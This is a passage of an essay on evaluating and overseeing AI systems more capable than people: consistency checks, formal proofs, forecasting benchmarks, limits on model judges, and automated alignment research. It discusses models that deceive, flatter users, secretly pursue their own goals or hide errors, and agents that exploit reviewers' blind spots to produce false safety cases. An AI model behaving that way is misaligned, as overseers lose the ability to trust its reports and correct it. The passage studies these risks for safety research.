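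But their models had probably already learned much of the relevant science from ordinary text. The examples may mostly have shown them the form an answer should take, which easy examples can do as well as hard ones. The result is useful if a superhuman model already has the knowledge and only needs to understand the request. It is weaker evidence about whether a model will apply human standards correctly to questions where those standards are hard to interpret.

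### Consistency, proofs and outcomes

Some errors are visible without any knowledge of the right answer. If a model gives a 70% chance that a law will pass by December and a 45% chance that it won't, at least one figure must be wrong, because the two have to add up to 100%. In general,

error on "yes" + error on "no" ≥ |*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1|

so the two errors here add up to at least 15 percentage points, whatever the true probability is.

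In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecasts in which a sporting record got worse over time, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record. The chess result is the most relevant to scalable oversight, because the engine plays better than any person, yet people could still prove it had made a mistake.

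Passing the check doesn't show that a forecast is any good. If the two probabilities add up to one, the inequality puts the smallest possible error at zero, and the same is true for a model that always answers 50%. A model trained to pass more of these checks might also keep a false belief and learn to answer consistently with it.

Machine-checked proofs give a much stronger guarantee. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Nobody has to understand the proof, so the method would work just as well on a superhuman mathematician's proof. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one, which only five contestants had solved.

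People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the guarantee depends on this translation. If a person mistranslates a problem, the program will correctly confirm a proof of a different theorem. For many tasks, no translation exists. Nobody knows, for example, how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a theorem about billions of parameters, and a proof about a simplified description of the model would only be as useful as the description.

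Claims about the future can be scored by waiting for the outcome. *ForecastBench* (2024), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecaster responds, so the answer key doesn't depend on any expert's opinion. In its first results, expert human forecasters did better than the best language model. But getting a precise score this way takes a long time. It takes more than 60 resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster whose "90%" predictions come true 90% of the time from one whose "90%" predictions come true 80% of the time. An outcome may also arrive too late. A company can't safely release a dangerous model to check whether it was right about how the model would behave.

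### How many labels a model judge can save

When experts can judge only a few cases, researchers can have a model judge the rest. They can estimate the model judge's bias by comparing some of its verdicts with expert labels, then correct for it across the larger set. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, ICLR 2025) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no such method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

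In a simplified case, a judge grades a model on two-option questions by answering each question itself and marking the model wrong when they disagree. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, the judge is wrong in at least half of these disagreements, so its verdicts give only limited information about where the model failed.

Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth about whether each answer is correct. With an unlimited supply of free verdicts and the best standard correction, a study that would have needed *n* expert labels still needs

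*n* · (1 − ρ²)

and ρ² can't exceed one half under the condition on accuracy. The following example has a judge and a model that are both right 90% of the time.

| | No shared errors | Half of each one's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80% | 85% |
| Only the model right | 10% | 5% |
| Only the judge right | 10% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 5% |
| ρ² | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 | 556 | 802 |

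When a judge and the model it evaluates share half their errors, using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by only about a fifth, because it approves wrong answers that it would have given itself. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues also found a smaller reduction than the theoretical limit. The problem is worse for frontier models, because accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

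The bound doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model, which can save many more labels. It concerns only the precision of a measured score, so a weak judge may still help find individual mistakes. But halving the number of labels required doesn't help on a task where experts can't supply any correct ones.

### Ten measured failures and research without a measure

Whether a benchmark exists also determines which safety research AI systems can now do on their own. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other models. The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and invented claims, all of which existing benchmarks could score.

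For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and applied it to a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which took about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. It calculated what share of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that improved the scores on two benchmarks but left a third unchanged therefore scored zero overall.

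The best-scoring methods improved all ten behaviours on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly all the failures in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

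Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is uneven. The human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The chosen methods also had larger side effects than their passing the capability check suggests. They lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions for all ten failures, and the drop was 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

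Extrapolating from a single benchmark was unreliable even when people could judge all the measures involved. When the agents optimised one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise to other measures of the same behaviour. Several varied benchmarks gave much better evidence, but somebody had to know enough about the failure to build them. Chen and colleagues say that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to justify one.

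They chose these failures partly because of an argument by Bowkis and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents trained on human approval would make the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. The agents could then produce a convincing but false case that the next model is safe, without intending to deceive.

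An error might come from how the results of several studies are combined, rather than from any single study. Suppose that ten studies all find no sign that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and that each would miss such a model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, and would all miss the model if that assumption is false, then a 5% chance that it is false makes the chance at least 5%. Someone has to estimate how far the studies depend on each other, because no benchmark measures this.

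Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current oversight protocols can solve this. Debate can divide a safety argument into smaller questions, but some of these, such as how relevant a particular experiment is, will still require judgement. The answers are also uncertain and correlated, and existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine them.

The paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, and its strongest assumption is that safety researchers won't be able to learn from their errors in time. So far they often have. For example, OpenAI noticed within days that its updated GPT-4o was sycophantic and withdrew the update. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with errors that come to light only after a company has deployed a model capable of catastrophic harm. Their warning depends on how dangerous that model is and how long it could conceal the problem, and we can't infer either from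 past mistakes with weaker models.

One proposed test uses research projects completed after the model's training data ends, so that people know the results but the model doesn't. In another, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. Both tests would measure judgement on work much closer to real research than exam questions are. But completed projects involve questions that people managed to settle, so the tests may leave out those on which human judgement is worst.

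### Whether today's evidence carries over

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued for caution in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He thinks that current models are fairly well aligned, but that this is only modest evidence about the future. At the time, people could still find problems in models by reading records of what the models had done. Other models sometimes helped because the records were long, but he didn't think the work was beyond human understanding. In his view, the hard version of the problem begins when people can no longer establish the truth by reading the records, and developers hadn't yet reached that point. His colleague Jan Leike told the publication *Transformer* much the same.

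GPQA is consistent with this, because a model can outscore specialists on exam questions while people can still read its work and find most of its serious mistakes. But GPQA suggests that the change will happen at different times in different fields, so people may become unable to judge models' work on some tasks while they can still judge it comfortably on others.

One reply to Hubinger is that developers can avoid large gaps through a form of nested oversight, in which each trusted model helps people oversee the next. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope, but he expects each step to be larger than the last because he thinks capabilities are growing exponentially. His critics answer that whether growth is exponential depends on the unit. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Neither unit measures how much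 harder each new model is for its predecessor to oversee, which is what matters for nested oversight.

Hubinger places some hope in methods that don't depend on judging outputs. Researchers who examine a model's internal activity might detect deception even if they can't follow its work, and he sees no fundamental reason for this to become harder as models improve. He also wants researchers to test a whole training procedure on models with planted faults before they use it on a system they can't evaluate. That would be better than no test, but it still relies on planted faults resembling natural ones.

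Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate and co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, is more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the risks of advanced AI for more than two decades. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of their public debate that August, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning a superhuman system to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

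In a separate discussion, Irving said that later scalable oversight experiments lacked the statistical power to detect tangled, obfuscated arguments, so his optimism doesn't rest on the existing experiments where that risk is concerned. If one debate in fifty contained such an argument, a study of a hundred debates would include about two. Irving wanted more studies with people and datasets designed to provoke the problem.
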